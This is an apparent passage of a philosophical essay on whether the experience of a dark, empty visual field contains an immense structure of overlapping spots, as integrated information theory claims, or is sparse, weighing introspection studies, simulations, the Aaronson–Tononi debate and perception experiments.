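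The best-known evidence that guided interviews help people describe their experience comes from a 2013 experiment by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues. They adapted a trick in which people choose the more attractive of two faces, receive the photograph they rejected, and are asked to explain why they chose it. People missed the switch about 80% of the time in the original experiment, but Petitmengin's participants detected it 80% of the time when an interviewer first guided them through describing how they had chosen.

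That is a large improvement, but the experimenters could check the answers because they knew which face each person had picked. Nobody has an independent record of whether a dark field felt like a surface or a space. Guided recall may help people remember what they did without helping them describe an unchanging field, which has no sequence of events to go back through.

Schwitzgebel used Hurlburt's beeper to study visual experience with the eyes closed. Five volunteers kept their eyes closed for two hours at a stretch, and at each beep they judged whether they had just been having any visual experience. To explain what "none" meant, Schwitzgebel asked them to consider the region behind their heads, which they all agreed was blank rather than black, and to imagine that blankness spreading over everything.

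Across 55 samples, the volunteers reported sensory visual experience 58% of the time and no visual experience, not even a mental image, 25% of the time. One person reported seeing something in all ten of their samples, and another in none of their nine. In eight of the twelve samples from near darkness, the volunteers reported no visual sensory experience, not even of blackness. People who sit in the dark thinking about something else may therefore have no dark expanse to describe. They may also have experienced one without noticing it, and the interviews could not establish which explanation is right.

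In *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel debated how accurately people can describe their own experience, drawing on their joint interviews with one young woman about moments sampled with a beeper. Hurlburt agreed that people are often badly wrong about what their experience is like in general. But he argued that these mistakes come largely from asking people to generalize, and that careful, practiced interviews about single moments avoid most of them. Schwitzgebel thought the interviews still left plenty of room for error from the participant's memory and preconceptions and from pressure by the interviewer.

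Hurlburt's reply is of limited help with empty space because his method is strongest on whether something was present at a given moment, such as a spoken word or an image of a face. The disputes about an expanse concern features that would be present all the time, and Schwitzgebel's volunteers disagreed even about whether there was a field. Repeated sampling might show that one person reliably says "surface" and another "space", but showing that they were seeing different things would take further evidence, perhaps like the link between alpha rhythms and fading.

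## How much structure could the experience of empty space contain?

Reports from uniform fields do not show whether the experience consists of countless overlapping regions. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) argue in detail that it does. They begin with what they think anyone can find by inspecting an experience of space, then look for a physical system with a matching structure. A reader can accept their description of the experience without accepting their claims about brains.

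### Spots and how they overlap

Haun and Tononi start with a glimpse of the night sky, which they treat as a flat canvas. They ignore depth and try to set color aside as well, because a red canvas would be just as extended as a black one. A spot on this canvas can be as small as a star or as large as the whole sky. They argue that the spots feel like parts of one space because of how they overlap:

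- **Reflexivity:** every spot overlaps itself.
- **Inclusion:** every spot contains smaller spots or lies inside larger ones.
- **Connection:** every spot partly overlaps some other spot, and the part they share is also a spot.
- **Fusion:** every spot partly overlaps some other spot, and the two together make up a further spot.

There are exceptions at both ends of the scale. Nothing larger contains the whole canvas, and the smallest points contain nothing smaller.

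Tononi and Boly use reflexivity in comparing space with time, though it may look too trivial to list. On their account, the parts of experienced time are moments, and each moment points away from itself, from now towards then. They think this is why time feels as if it flows and space does not.

### Three cells, then sixty-four

A row of three cells, A, B and C, gives a simple example of these overlaps. If any unbroken stretch counts as a spot, the row has six spots: A, B, C, AB, BC and ABC. In nine pairs, one spot lies strictly inside the other: A and B lie inside AB, B and C lie inside BC, and all five smaller spots lie inside ABC. Only AB and BC partly overlap. They share B, which is a spot, and together they cover ABC, which is also a spot, so the pair provides both a connection and a fusion. The other five pairs, such as A and C, share no cells.

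Three cells are too few for most spots to have all four properties. A, for instance, doesn't partly overlap anything. The numbers rise quickly in larger spaces:

| | Row of 3 cells | Row of 8 cells | 8 by 8 grid, rectangles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 6 | 36 | 1,296 |
| Pairs in which one spot contains the other | 9 | 294 | 107,604 |
| Pairs that partly overlap | 1 | 126 | 275,436 |
| Pairs with no cell in common | 5 | 210 | 456,120 |

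Each rectangle in the grid combines one of 36 stretches across with one of 36 stretches down, which gives 1,296 rectangles. There are more spots than this, because two overlapping rectangles often join into an L or a cross, and fusion requires that shape to be a spot too.

The count of 1,296 depends on how finely we divide the field, so it is not an estimate of what a person experiences. Halving the width and height of each cell would raise it to 18,496. The table shows that very few cells are enough to produce a great many parts and overlaps, all of which follow from the words "an 8 by 8 grid".

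### From overlap to distance

Haun and Tononi use these overlaps to define several more familiar features of space. The row of three cells is enough to illustrate them.

- **Region:** all the spots that a spot contains. The region of AB consists of A, B and AB itself.
- **Location:** all the spots that contain it. Haun and Tononi compare this to an address, which gives the larger places that a place is in. A lies inside AB and ABC, whereas B lies inside AB, BC and ABC.
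- **Size:** the number of spots it contains, counting itself. A has size one, AB three and ABC six.
- **Boundary:** the smallest spots that partly overlap it. The boundary of AB is BC, and AB has no boundary on its other side, where the space ends.
- **Distance:** the smallest spot that takes in both of two spots. For A and B this is AB, and for A and C it is the larger spot ABC, so C is farther from A than B is.

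None of this requires measurement. The definition of a boundary also fits an odd feature of the visual field, which ends without seeming to have an edge with more space beyond it. On this account, the whole canvas has no boundary because no spot lies only partly within it.

Other features fit less well. A stretch of two cells has size three and a stretch of four has size ten, so this measure would have to be converted to match the judgment that one line looks twice as long as another. Haun and Tononi suggest a more precise measure, the number of ways to break a spot down into points, but leave open how closely their distances behave like ordinary ones. The overlaps in the row are also the same from either end, so they don't account for the difference between left and right. Haun and Tononi acknowledge that they have not explained depth or the sense that space has a center.

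### Could an expanse make do with fewer parts?

These spots might exist only on paper, so Haun and Tononi test whether the experience needs them by imagining that some are missing. If an experience contained only the smallest points, nothing would unite them into a larger area. If it contained only the whole canvas, it would be an undifferentiated "lump". If it contained the points and the whole but nothing in between, every point would belong to the whole, but the points would have no order. They conclude that space cannot feel extended without all the intermediate spots.

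This rules out three sparse experiences. Another would contain only points and the fact that some are next to each other. In the row of three, knowing that A is next to B and B is next to C is enough to determine the order. Haun and Tononi consider a similar proposal about the brain, in which connections between neighboring neurons encode which places are neighbors. They object that no neural units could encode every distance present in the experience.

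Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, develop this argument from distance. They ask the reader to imagine looking at a dark screen and reporting "a vast, empty canvas". Five dashed ovals then flash up at once. There are ten distances between them, too many to report after a brief flash. Ellia and colleagues argue that the viewer could not see where the ovals are without seeing how far apart they are, and could not see how far apart they are without seeing the spots in between. Without those spots, the distance would collapse.

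It is easy to agree that two ovals look far apart only if there seems to be space between them, but less obvious that this space must consist of countless separate spots. A navigation app, for example, can give the distance between two towns without any record of the fields between them. Ellia and colleagues would say that the app calculates the distance on request, while the viewer has all ten distances at once. A skeptic disputes whether people experience that much or infer it afterwards.

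Haun and Tononi also argue that a bright blot cannot appear "out of nowhere", so a dark spot of the same size must already have been there for the blot to fill. But the blot seems to show only that the viewer could see something at that place, which philosophers who describe empty space as a potential location for objects already accept.

### What integrated information theory adds

The argument so far uses only introspection and counting. IIT adds a claim about what the spots physically are.

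Tononi holds that every experience has a structure made up of *distinctions*, which are its parts, and *relations*, which bind them. In an experience of space, the spots are distinctions and their overlaps are relations. IIT describes physical systems in parallel terms. In a set of neurons, some firing and some silent, the current state of any group makes certain earlier and later states of the set more likely. If splitting the group would lose some of this causal power, the group specifies a causal distinction. Distinctions are bound by a causal relation when their causes or effects fall on the same neurons in the same state.

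IIT identifies an experience with the complete structure of these causal distinctions and relations, provided the system is the one hardest to reduce to its parts, as measured by its integrated information, Φ (phi). If this is right, each spot in a dark field has a causal counterpart in the brain, and we could in principle find out how much the experience contains by counting the distinctions and relations. Grasso and colleagues present the identity as a conjecture, so we can't be more confident in these counts than in the conjecture.

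### Eight units, all switched off

Haun and Tononi guessed that a physical system arranged as a grid would have the structure of space, because many areas at the back of the cortex have neurons laid out in a grid and connected to their neighbors. They simulated a small one-dimensional grid, a row of eight units labeled A to H, each either on or off. Each unit influenced itself strongly and its neighbors a quarter as much, and the more input a unit received, the more likely it was to be on at the next step. They set all eight units to off, which is the closest the model comes to a dark, objectless field.

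Eight units form 255 possible groups, which Haun and Tononi call candidate mechanisms. For each group, they looked for the cause and the effect that splitting the group would weaken most. The pair CD, for example, had its most irreducible effect on C and D themselves, which it made more likely to stay off. This effect scored 0.081 and the corresponding cause scored 0.052. In IIT, a distinction's score is the lower of the two. Of the 255 groups, 133 specified irreducible distinctions, and the other 122 did nothing beyond what their parts did.

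Haun and Tononi report 7,976 relations between pairs of distinctions and more than 870,000 among trios. But 133 distinctions can form only 383,306 trios, so Haun and Tononi apparently counted some trios more than once, since a trio's causes and effects can overlap in different combinations.

On this theory, whether an experience feels spatial depends more on how its distinctions overlap than on how many there are. Of the row's 133 distinctions, 117 overlapped others in the way extended space requires, and the remaining 16 had causes and effects covering only a single unit. Haun and Tononi then scrambled the connections, making some of them negative. The scrambled network had more distinctions, 153, but none of them was extended, so according to the theory it would not feel like space.

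The match between distinctions and spots is looser than "one-to-one" suggests. A row of eight cells has only 36 unbroken stretches, far fewer than the 133 distinctions. Some of the extra distinctions come from groups with a gap, such as C and E without D, and it is hard to say what these would correspond to in the experience of an unbroken expanse. Haun and Tononi accept that introspection cannot pick out single distinctions. When people attend to a spot, they highlight a whole bundle of distinctions, so the finer match is an inference to the best explanation. Introspection may support the general pattern but not the specific number of distinctions.

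Haun and Tononi tried two variations to test whether the structure survives when the field is no longer uniform. When they switched on the four middle units, like a bright patch on a dark canvas, 75 of the 133 distinctions remained extended. When they instead made those units slightly more sensitive, to imitate attention, 112 did. They conclude that the experience would still be spatial in both cases, but the drop from 117 to 75 is awkward, because a lamp in a fog doesn't make the fog seem much less like a space. They note that the effect of a bright patch depends strongly on how the units respond to their inputs.

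The simulation is also much simpler than a brain. Haun and Tononi illustrated only three distinctions in a two-dimensional grid, and they call a full calculation for real cortical areas unrealistic at present. They did not calculate Φ even for the row of eight, because they were studying the quality of experience rather than its quantity.

### Why the possible number of relations explodes

Tononi and Boly describe the number of distinctions and relations in a large system as "hyper-astronomical". A system of n units has 2^n − 1 groups of units, each of which might specify a distinction. A relation can bind any group of distinctions, including a group of one, since a distinction's own cause and effect can overlap. A system can therefore have up to 2^(2^n − 1) − 1 relations. This number grows double-exponentially, meaning that its exponent itself grows exponentially with n.

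Tononi and Boly work through the smallest cases. Two units, X and Y, can have at most three distinctions: X, Y and XY. These allow seven relations: three involving a single distinction, three involving a pair and one involving all three. Four units can have at most 15 distinctions and 32,767 relations. For eight units, the same calculation gives about 6 × 10^76 relations.

These numbers are upper bounds, reached only if every group of units is irreducible and every group of distinctions overlaps. The simulated row had 133 of a possible 255 distinctions, so it did not meet the first condition.

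Space cannot meet the second condition, because spots at opposite ends of an expanse have nothing in common. The six spots in the row of three cells can form 63 groups, but only 23 have a cell that all their members share. In a row of eight cells, about 2.5 million of the nearly 69 billion groups have such a cell. Any structure in which some things are far from others must fall well below the upper bound.

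Tononi and Boly do not claim that the brain has this much structure. They leave to future work the conditions under which a system can grow large without breaking up into smaller ones. If the brain meets those conditions, they still expect its structure to be hyper-astronomically rich.

Even 2.5 million is a lot for eight cells, and it is doubtful that this number measures how much anyone experiences. We can work out which groups of spots share a cell from the 36 spots alone, so the millions of relations add no information. Someone who counts spots and someone who counts groups would give very different figures for the same row without disagreeing about anything in it.

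Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* raises a similar puzzle about what defenders of IIT mean by the "amount" of consciousness in a grid. They presumably don't mean the number of experiences it has or how loud those experiences are. Counting the possibilities an experience rules out wouldn't help either, because even the experience of a blank wall rules out infinitely many.

### The blank wall and the conscious grid

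Grids are very simple, which led to a well-known dispute about IIT in 2014. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson began it with *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He argued that the theory gives absurd results because it implies that a simple circuit for correcting errors in data would, if large enough, be far more conscious than a human being. Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, telling Aaronson in the title to stare at a blank wall and reconsider. He accepted the conclusion and went further, saying that even a flat square grid of simple logic gates would be conscious.

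Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* quotes at length the essay in which Tononi gave an early version of the argument about empty space. Tononi wrote that someone who stares at a blank screen is immediately aware of all its locations, including which are left or right of others and which are near or far, without calculating anything. He argued that since the experience has these relations, some physical mechanism must specify them through its causal power, and that a two-dimensional grid can do this whether its elements are on or off.

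Aaronson first replied that seeing a wall is not the same as being one. Enjoying the smell of a rose doesn't mean the rose can smell you. In a later post, he agreed that Tononi would never argue that something is conscious merely because people have rich experiences of it, and apologized for seeming to suggest otherwise.

The joke is still useful because it is easy to confuse the wall with the grid of neurons at the back of the viewer's head. Tononi's argument is about the neurons. He argues from the structure of an experience to whatever in the brain supports it, and his argument applies to a grid of logic gates only if one also accepts IIT's identity claim.

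Aaronson preferred a different objection, that the same argument should apply to a line. Looking at a rope is also a structured experience. Some points are left of others, some lie between others, and all of them have a natural order from one end to the other, which the points on a wall lack. If the experience of a wall is evidence that a grid is conscious, the experience of a rope should be evidence that a line is conscious. Yet a single line of logic gates would have a tiny Φ, so by IIT's standards it would not be conscious.

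A defender can answer that people see ropes and walls with the same two-dimensional areas of cortex, so we can't learn anything about lines of gates from seeing a rope. A commenter on Aaronson's post, writing as Will, similarly suggested that perhaps no one-dimensional structure in the brain plays a significant role in consciousness. This is a good answer, but it means that the case for the conscious grid depends on neuroscience and on IIT's requirement of integration, and rather little on the experience of staring at the wall.

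In a later simulation, Haun and Tononi calculated in full the structure of a line, including its spots and distances, though they allow that the line might be part of a larger grid. If Aaronson is right about lines, a system can have the structure of one-dimensional space and still, by IIT's own standards, have no experience of it.

The two also disagreed about how much weight to give common sense. Aaronson compared IIT to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice, and so can't be measuring heat. Tononi pointed out that people once found it obvious that the Sun orbits the Earth. He argued that a theory should explain established facts, such as why consciousness depends on the cortex and not on the cerebellum, rather than match common sense. Aaronson thought this was inconsistent, because if we can take it as a fact that the cerebellum is unconscious, we should be able to do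 the same for a grid of gates.

Another commenter, Adam McKenty, defended Tononi with a clever analogy. We can feel heat in many things, but each of us can directly observe consciousness only in our own case. People who had only ever felt heat in an electric kettle might similarly insist that a frying pan cannot be hot because it has no plug. The analogy weakens Aaronson's appeal to intuition, although it gives no positive reason to think that the grid is conscious.

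Readers who find the idea of a conscious grid absurd have a reason to reject IIT's identity claim and the hyper-astronomical numbers that depend on it. They can still agree that a dark sky has a left and a right, and that a small patch of it lies inside a larger one.

### Does Φ measure the wrong thing?

Björn Merker, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf broadened the objection in *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2022). They argued that Φ measures how efficiently a network with varied parts passes information around as a whole, a useful property that IIT wrongly equates with consciousness. On their reading, IIT implies that electrical power grids, gene-regulation networks and social networks are conscious.

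Tononi and several colleagues replied that these critics had misrepresented the theory. On their account, integrated information has nothing to do with passing information around, and only select physical systems can support consciousness. Tononi and Boly's later overview contrasts integrated information with Shannon information, the standard measure in communication theory, which concerns statistical links between a source and a target. Integrated information concerns the causal power that a system in its present state has over itself. For example, the row of eight silent units has 133 distinctions even though every unit is off.

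This answers the complaint about information transfer, but not the more basic doubt about whether the kind of causal power Φ measures is experience. Merker and colleagues' list of strange candidates also remains an objection unless calculations show that those systems have low integration.

### Do changed connections warp space?

IIT has some unusual consequences that researchers can try to test. One is that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it is able to fire, but not if an injury has disabled it. In most accounts of vision, by contrast, neurons matter when they fire. If IIT is right, a cortical grid with very little activity should support an experience of pure extended space.

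Tononi and Boly cite an exploratory study of meditators who reached states of "pure presence". The electrical activity at their scalps weakened, especially in the fast gamma band. This suggests that their neurons were firing less, provided that muscle signals did not distort the recordings. Reduced firing is compatible with IIT, but the cortex was still active, and the remaining activity might have produced the experience.

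The connections between neighboring neurons matter even more to the theory. *Of maps and grids* (Grasso, Haun and Tononi, 2021) compared two model networks that directed the eyes to a target equally well. Only the network with connections between neighbors had a causal structure like that of extended space. If IIT is right, two systems could do the same things with spatial information even though only one experiences space. To test the theory in people, researchers have to change these connections and ask how space looks.

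In *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, Song, Haun and Tononi (2017) repeatedly flashed two points at the same moment in separate parts of the visual field, hoping to strengthen the connections between the corresponding neurons. Afterwards, participants saw the distance between the two points as shorter. They also saw distances between points that had not been used in the training as shorter.

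This was a successful prediction of an effect few people would have expected. But Song and colleagues inferred the stronger connections from the training, and Tononi and Boly say only that activity was "presumably" unchanged. According to *Beyond accommodation*, researchers who explain consciousness in terms of computation have also cited the result, as evidence that connections between neighboring neurons set up the relations among experienced qualities. One can accept that these connections shape perceived distance without believing that an experience is identical to a causal structure.

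Brain injuries offer a stronger test. People who lose the visual cortex on one side often do not notice at first that half of their visual field is gone. Haun and Tononi take this to mean that the space itself has disappeared, not just the things in it, and they cite evidence that imagined space shrinks too. Alternatively, the patients may still have a sense of the whole space but no longer get information about part of it.

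*Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (Haun, Monai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to decide between these explanations. A scotoma is a blind area in the visual field, here caused by damage to the visual cortex. The researchers aim to recruit 24 patients at each of two sites, and a similar number of people without such damage. Patients will compare a distance that stretches across the blind area with one in an intact part of the field and say which looks longer. Tononi's side of the collaboration predicts that distances across the blind area will look too short. Supporters of active inference, the theory that the brain constructs space through predictions it tests by acting, expect no shrinkage. Supporters of neurorepresentationalism, which gives a larger role to combining signals from the senses and the body, expect little or none.

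Healthy eyes allow a similar test, because each has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) plan three experiments with 32 participants each, who will judge distances, the sizes of circles and the curvature of moving paths. They say IIT can be taken to predict that people experience less space at the blind spot, because less visual cortex corresponds to it. Earlier studies found little or no distortion there, which counts against any large effect, though they were designed to answer a different question. Data collection was under way when Abbatecola and colleagues wrote the protocol.

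Both protocols include predictions made in advance, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Substantial shrinkage of perceived distance across a scotoma would count against active inference, whereas slight shrinkage would fit both IIT and neurorepresentationalism. If nothing shrinks, IIT will have failed a test that Tononi's side helped to design. But Ellia and colleagues hold that the way space feels can change without a change in performance, and judging which distance looks longer is a kind of performance.

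## Do we really experience that structure, or only infer it?

Tononi and Boly accept that people rarely notice how much an empty expanse contains. They think we can come to realize it by "introspecting what it must take" for an experience to feel the way it does. The word "must" shows that this is partly an inference, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A dark, objectless field feels extended.
2. Wherever people attend in the field, they find a spot that overlaps other spots and lies inside larger ones.
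3. So all of these spots and relations were already part of the experience before anyone attended to them.

Many people would grant the first two steps, but the third, from "available if I attend" to "already experienced", does not follow. Someone who opens a refrigerator finds the light on every time, but that is no reason to think it stays on when the door is shut. Similarly, attending to a region of the dark field might create the spot that the person finds there.

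Haun and Tononi's argument about missing spots is meant to show that we experience this structure rather than only infer it. If an experience with only the smallest points, or only the whole canvas, would not feel extended, then the spots in between must already be part of our experience. This inference depends on whether the argument has ruled out every experience that has fewer spots but still feels extended.

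More introspection will not show whether we experience that structure or only infer it, even if Tononi and Boly are right about how introspection works. They describe it as "pinging", in which neurons in the conscious part of the brain send signals through the prefrontal cortex to other neurons in the conscious part. These respond more or less strongly depending on how excitable they are. A person who attends to a spot in a dark field may therefore cause silent neurons to fire. IIT implies that those neurons contributed to the experience while they were silent, but a person can't confirm this by making them fire.

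### The case for sparse experience

In 2016 Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher argued that people see much less at any moment than they think. Defenders of this view rely heavily on *inattentional blindness*, in which people miss something in plain view because they are busy with another task. In the best-known case, viewers counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues report in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) that about half of viewers miss the gorilla, and that in some earlier experiments with briefly flashed shapes more than 80% missed the unexpected one. People can also miss large changes, a failure psychologists call *change blindness*. In one demonstration, hotel guests did not notice that the clerk who handed them their keys was not the clerk they had first spoken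 to.

Researchers have also estimated how many items people take in. In one experiment, discussed in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*, people judged whether two arrays of 25 colored dots were the same. When the arrays differed but had similar overall statistics, people performed as though they had seen only four or five dots, but when the statistics differed too, they performed as though they had seen almost all of them. Cohen and his co-authors concluded that people experience a few individual items plus a statistical summary of the rest. The scene seems full of detail because people can take in more of it whenever they pay attention.

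A uniform field has no individual items and is the same everywhere, so its summary could hardly be shorter. If Cohen et al. are right, looking into darkness may be about the sparsest visual experience a person can have, and the phrase "an empty expanse" leaves out almost nothing of the experience.

The evidence for sparse experience is weaker than it looks. Viewers may have seen the gorilla and immediately forgotten it, a possibility known as inattentional amnesia. Cohen later tested whether people are better at finding changes in images they already know. Nautilus reports that he and his colleagues concluded from this work that people are aware of much more than psychologists have traditionally thought. *An embarrassment of richnesses* goes further, arguing that the blindness experiments are compatible with experience being as rich as it seems.

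The experiments also concern objects and changes, and an empty field has neither. A viewer who misses the gorilla still sees players moving near the middle of a screen, with gaps between them. Haun, Tononi and their co-authors make this reply in the symposium, though they agree that inattentional blindness is real and that experience is surprisingly limited in some ways.

### Twelve letters and the space around them

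On the other side, the most influential evidence is an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. He briefly flashed twelve letters in three rows of four, and people could name only three or four of them. But when a tone just after the flash indicated which row to report, they could name almost every letter in it. They didn't know beforehand which row that would be, so they must still have had most of the display available when the tone sounded.

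The philosopher Ned Block concluded that experience "overflows" cognitive access. On this view, people consciously see nearly all the letters, but working memory has room for only a few. *More than words* (Hirschhorn and Mudrik, 2024) reviews the main replies. People may have had an ambiguous experience of some letters, which the cue helped them resolve, or their brains may have stored the letters unconsciously.

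In a later variant, people recalled letters from one row and also judged how varied the letters' colors were, either in that row or in the others. They judged the other rows about as well as that one, and judging colors didn't make them worse at recalling letters. Block argued that they must have experienced the individual colors. Critics answered that someone can see that a group is colorful without seeing each color in it. A skeptic about spots can similarly say that someone can see that a field is extended without seeing each region in it.

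In *Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?* (2017), Haun, Tononi and colleagues argue that both sides have focused too narrowly on the letters. People in Sperling's experiment could also have reported that the marks were black, that they stood in rows and columns, and that the bright background contained "a multitude of distinguishable locations", each with its own neighbors. They could even have said confidently that they hadn't seen a Bernese mountain dog. They didn't report any of this because nobody asked them to. Haun and colleagues think that psychologists take experienced space for granted and so leave it out when they list what people see.

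This is a good point about the limits of the experiments, but it doesn't establish how much the space contains. In the symposium, Cristian Giron, Hakwan Lau and J.D. Knotts ask why such a report would not itself be a summary, or "gist". The question is especially hard to answer for locations, because "many places, each with neighbors" is true of any surface, and a person could say it from a very general impression.

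Haun and Tononi (2025) develop the argument by distinguishing three levels of visual experience, which Tononi and Boly summarize. The top level is a summary of the scene and its objects, such as "a kitchen with a kettle". The middle level consists of groupings of edges, colors and textures into contours and surfaces. The bottom level is visual space itself, which is made up of spots and their relations, and everything else is attached to it. Haun and Tononi accept that vision is sparse at the top level, where it serves recognition and action. But they argue that nobody can see the kettle without seeing the groupings that make it up, or see those groupings without seeing the space they are in. The dependence goes only one way, because a person can see an empty canvas without any groupings.

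An empty expanse consists only of the base level, so estimates of how many objects people see do not apply to it. Objects need a space to appear in, but this does not show that the space consists of an immense number of separately experienced spots. To show that, Haun and Tononi still need their argument about missing spots.

Tononi and Boly also make the claim harder to test by saying that much of what we experience has no functional counterpart. If someone watches a stream of colorful splatters without trying to do anything with them, even remember them, they say the experience is immensely rich although hardly anything functionally relevant is happening. Experiments measure what people can do with what they see, so on this view a person could pass or fail almost any test of vision without showing how much they experienced.

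### What newer experiments can show about a blank field

Nartker and colleagues tested whether people who report noticing nothing have really seen nothing, in five experiments with more than 25,000 participants in total. In the first, participants saw a cross for a fifth of a second and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared off to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on, and 63.6% of these "non-noticers" chose correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. In the third experiment, even the 204 non-noticers who were highly confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

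In the fifth experiment, the unexpected object stayed on screen for five seconds while people counted how often some moving squares bounced off the walls of the display. Some participants were shown no extra object, so the researchers could measure how willing people were to say they had noticed one. Only about 7% of this group said they had noticed something, compared with 71% of those who were shown an object. From these figures, Nartker and colleagues calculated that people lean towards saying "no" when they are unsure.

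This seriously weakens the argument from "I didn't notice anything" to "I didn't experience anything". It gives much less support to the view that experience is rich, because the non-noticers' sensitivity was small and could reflect unconscious processing. Nartker and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with a degraded awareness of the object.

One result is a slight problem for Haun and Tononi's view that people experience features only at locations. In the fifth experiment, non-noticers did better than chance on the object's color and shape but not on which side of the display it had been on. If Haun and Tononi are right, anyone who experienced the shape should also have experienced it at some location. The non-noticers may have forgotten the side by the time they answered, or never consciously seen the shape. Nartker and colleagues had not predicted that non-noticers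 would beat chance on location, because the object kept moving.

This test would not work on an empty field, because it needs questions that a guesser would sometimes get wrong. Every spot in a uniform field looks the same, so anyone who knows that the field is dark all over can answer questions about its regions correctly, whether they experienced those regions or only inferred them.

Asking more questions does not help. In *Establishing a Massive-Report Paradigm to Reveal the Richness of Consciousness*, Tsuchiya, Walter and colleagues (2019) showed people natural images for 133 milliseconds, then asked more than 640 questions about each image, all about whether a given word fitted some part of it. They estimate that people could express at least 35 times more than in traditional experiments. That is impressive for a photograph of a street, but someone who knew only that a field was blank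 could answer every question about it.

Free descriptions may also be a poor measure of how detailed an experience is. In an earlier experiment, people saw photographs for 67 milliseconds and typed up to five words about each. The researchers scored how specific the shared words were to each picture and took high scores as a sign of detailed experience. Hirschhorn and Mudrik checked this by repeating the experiment with blurred and with black-and-white versions of the photographs. The scores should have fallen if they measured richness, but they did not fall in either the first set of experiments or a preregistered repeat, each with more than 200 people per version. Participants also named things that suited the scene but were not in the picture.

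So people can use equally specific words for pictures with very different amounts of detail. This supports Tononi and Boly's warning against judging the content of an experience by how easily people describe it. It also undermines Haun and colleagues' 2017 hope that analyzing natural speech would reveal how rich experience is.

### Do people overestimate the edges?

Most of an empty expanse lies in peripheral vision, where people seem to overestimate what they see. A large page of text looks sharp all over, but someone who stares at the middle can't read the words at the edges, even when attending carefully to them. Giron, Lau and Knotts cite experiments in which people were more willing to report a target in the periphery than in the center, even when they were equally good at detecting it in both places, so they were more likely to report peripheral targets that weren't there. Researchers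 call this *peripheral inflation*, and some have suggested that it explains why the whole visual field seems so detailed.

Haun and colleagues reply that such a bias matters for targets near the limit of visibility but hardly at all for things in plain view. *Deflating inflation* questions the link between how people make such decisions and how things look to them. These are fair objections. A person who says "yes" too readily may not have had a more detailed experience, or even a mistaken impression of one.

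The dispute about color bears more clearly on an empty field. Haun and colleagues argue that people see color perfectly well in the periphery if the colored patches are large enough, giving the example of a clear blue sky. Nico Orlandi, another contributor to the symposium, objects that everyday things do not grow when they move to the edge of our vision. But a sky already fills the field of view, so we have no special reason to doubt someone who says it looks blue all over.

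Space differs from color because peripheral vision is too coarse to separate small regions at the edges, even if the blue really extends that far. A viewer looking at text can discover this limit by trying to read the words there. There is no such test in an empty field, so a person who believes that its edges contain as many distinct places as its center is unlikely to notice the mistake.

### Extended, but not spot by spot

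Several philosophers hold that experience can include a region while leaving some details open. This is a middle position between the two that the debate so far may suggest, that a region is experienced in all its detail or not at all.

Rick Grush gives the example of a word at the edge of a page. On his view, the reader experiences it just as text, so it is "phenomenally present, but not as the specific word it is". Stazicker makes a related argument in *The Visual Presence of Determinable Properties*, which distinguishes general properties, such as being red, from exact ones, such as being a particular shade of scarlet. Vision is not sensitive to the finest details of a scene, so Stazicker argues that people experience properties that are less than fully exact.

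In *Low-Res Consciousness*, Yetter-Chappell agrees that experience can leave things out, but holds that it then definitely lacks the missing detail, so nothing about it is unsettled. When Yetter-Chappell looks straight ahead and attends to a lavender water bottle off to the side, the bottle looks light, colored and not red, but doesn't look any particular shade. A blurred eye chart is different because every part of the blur has a definite look, which a printer could reproduce.

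Yetter-Chappell thinks spatial relations can also be missing from experience. Someone who hears a jackhammer on the left and a baby crying on the right may have no impression of whether one is higher or farther away than the other. In vision, people find it hard to tell apart angles that differ by 40 degrees when the angles spin two and a half times a second. Even when we see books lying still on a desk, we surely don't experience the distance between them to the nearest nanometer.

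This suggests that people could experience a dark field as extended without experiencing each spot in it. They might sense the field stretching left and right, up and down, with no further divisions until they attend to part of it. A field with only a left and a right half, each with an upper and a lower part, contains nine rectangles, far fewer than the 8 by 8 grid in the last section. Haun and Tononi do not rule out this kind of experience, because none of the sparse experiences they reject has a few large, overlapping regions.

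They could reply that such a field would feel coarser than ours. A few regions would give a sense of left and right, but not of the many finer distances that, according to Ellia and colleagues, people see all at once when five ovals flash up on a screen. This may be right once the ovals are on the screen, but before they appear, it is hard to say what about the field would feel coarse. Both sides also agree that the experience has limited resolution, so for an empty field they disagree partly about where the limit is.

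Yetter-Chappell's discussion of triangles suggests a more radical alternative. If experience were built from pixels, we couldn't experience a triangle with no particular angles, since each pixel would have to be somewhere. But the building blocks might be larger, such as whole lines and edges, in which case we would abstract points from a line rather than build the line out of them. In the same way, an expanse might be a basic element of experience, and spots might be what people get when they divide it up.

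If this is true, Haun and Tononi have the order of explanation backwards. They say that a canvas feels extended because of how its spots overlap, but on this alternative, the spots overlap because they are portions of something already extended. Haun and Tononi can fairly object that this leaves the feeling of extension unexplained. Still, we can't assume that every feeling can be explained by smaller experienced parts.

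The middle position also has limits. Yetter-Chappell argues that if one experience can omit some detail of a given kind, another could in principle omit more. But as an experience loses spatial relations, it may gradually stop feeling spatial, as in her example of human smell, which gives us almost no information about where things are. So even if an expanse can omit most of its spots, it may not be able to omit nearly all of them.

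One of IIT's axioms holds that every experience is definite, containing all that it contains and nothing more. Tononi and Boly would therefore reject the idea that it is unsettled whether an experience includes a given spot. They could accept that an experience definitely has few spots, as Yetter-Chappell's view allows, but then they could not call every experience of darkness immensely rich.

### Is the richness a mistaken judgment?

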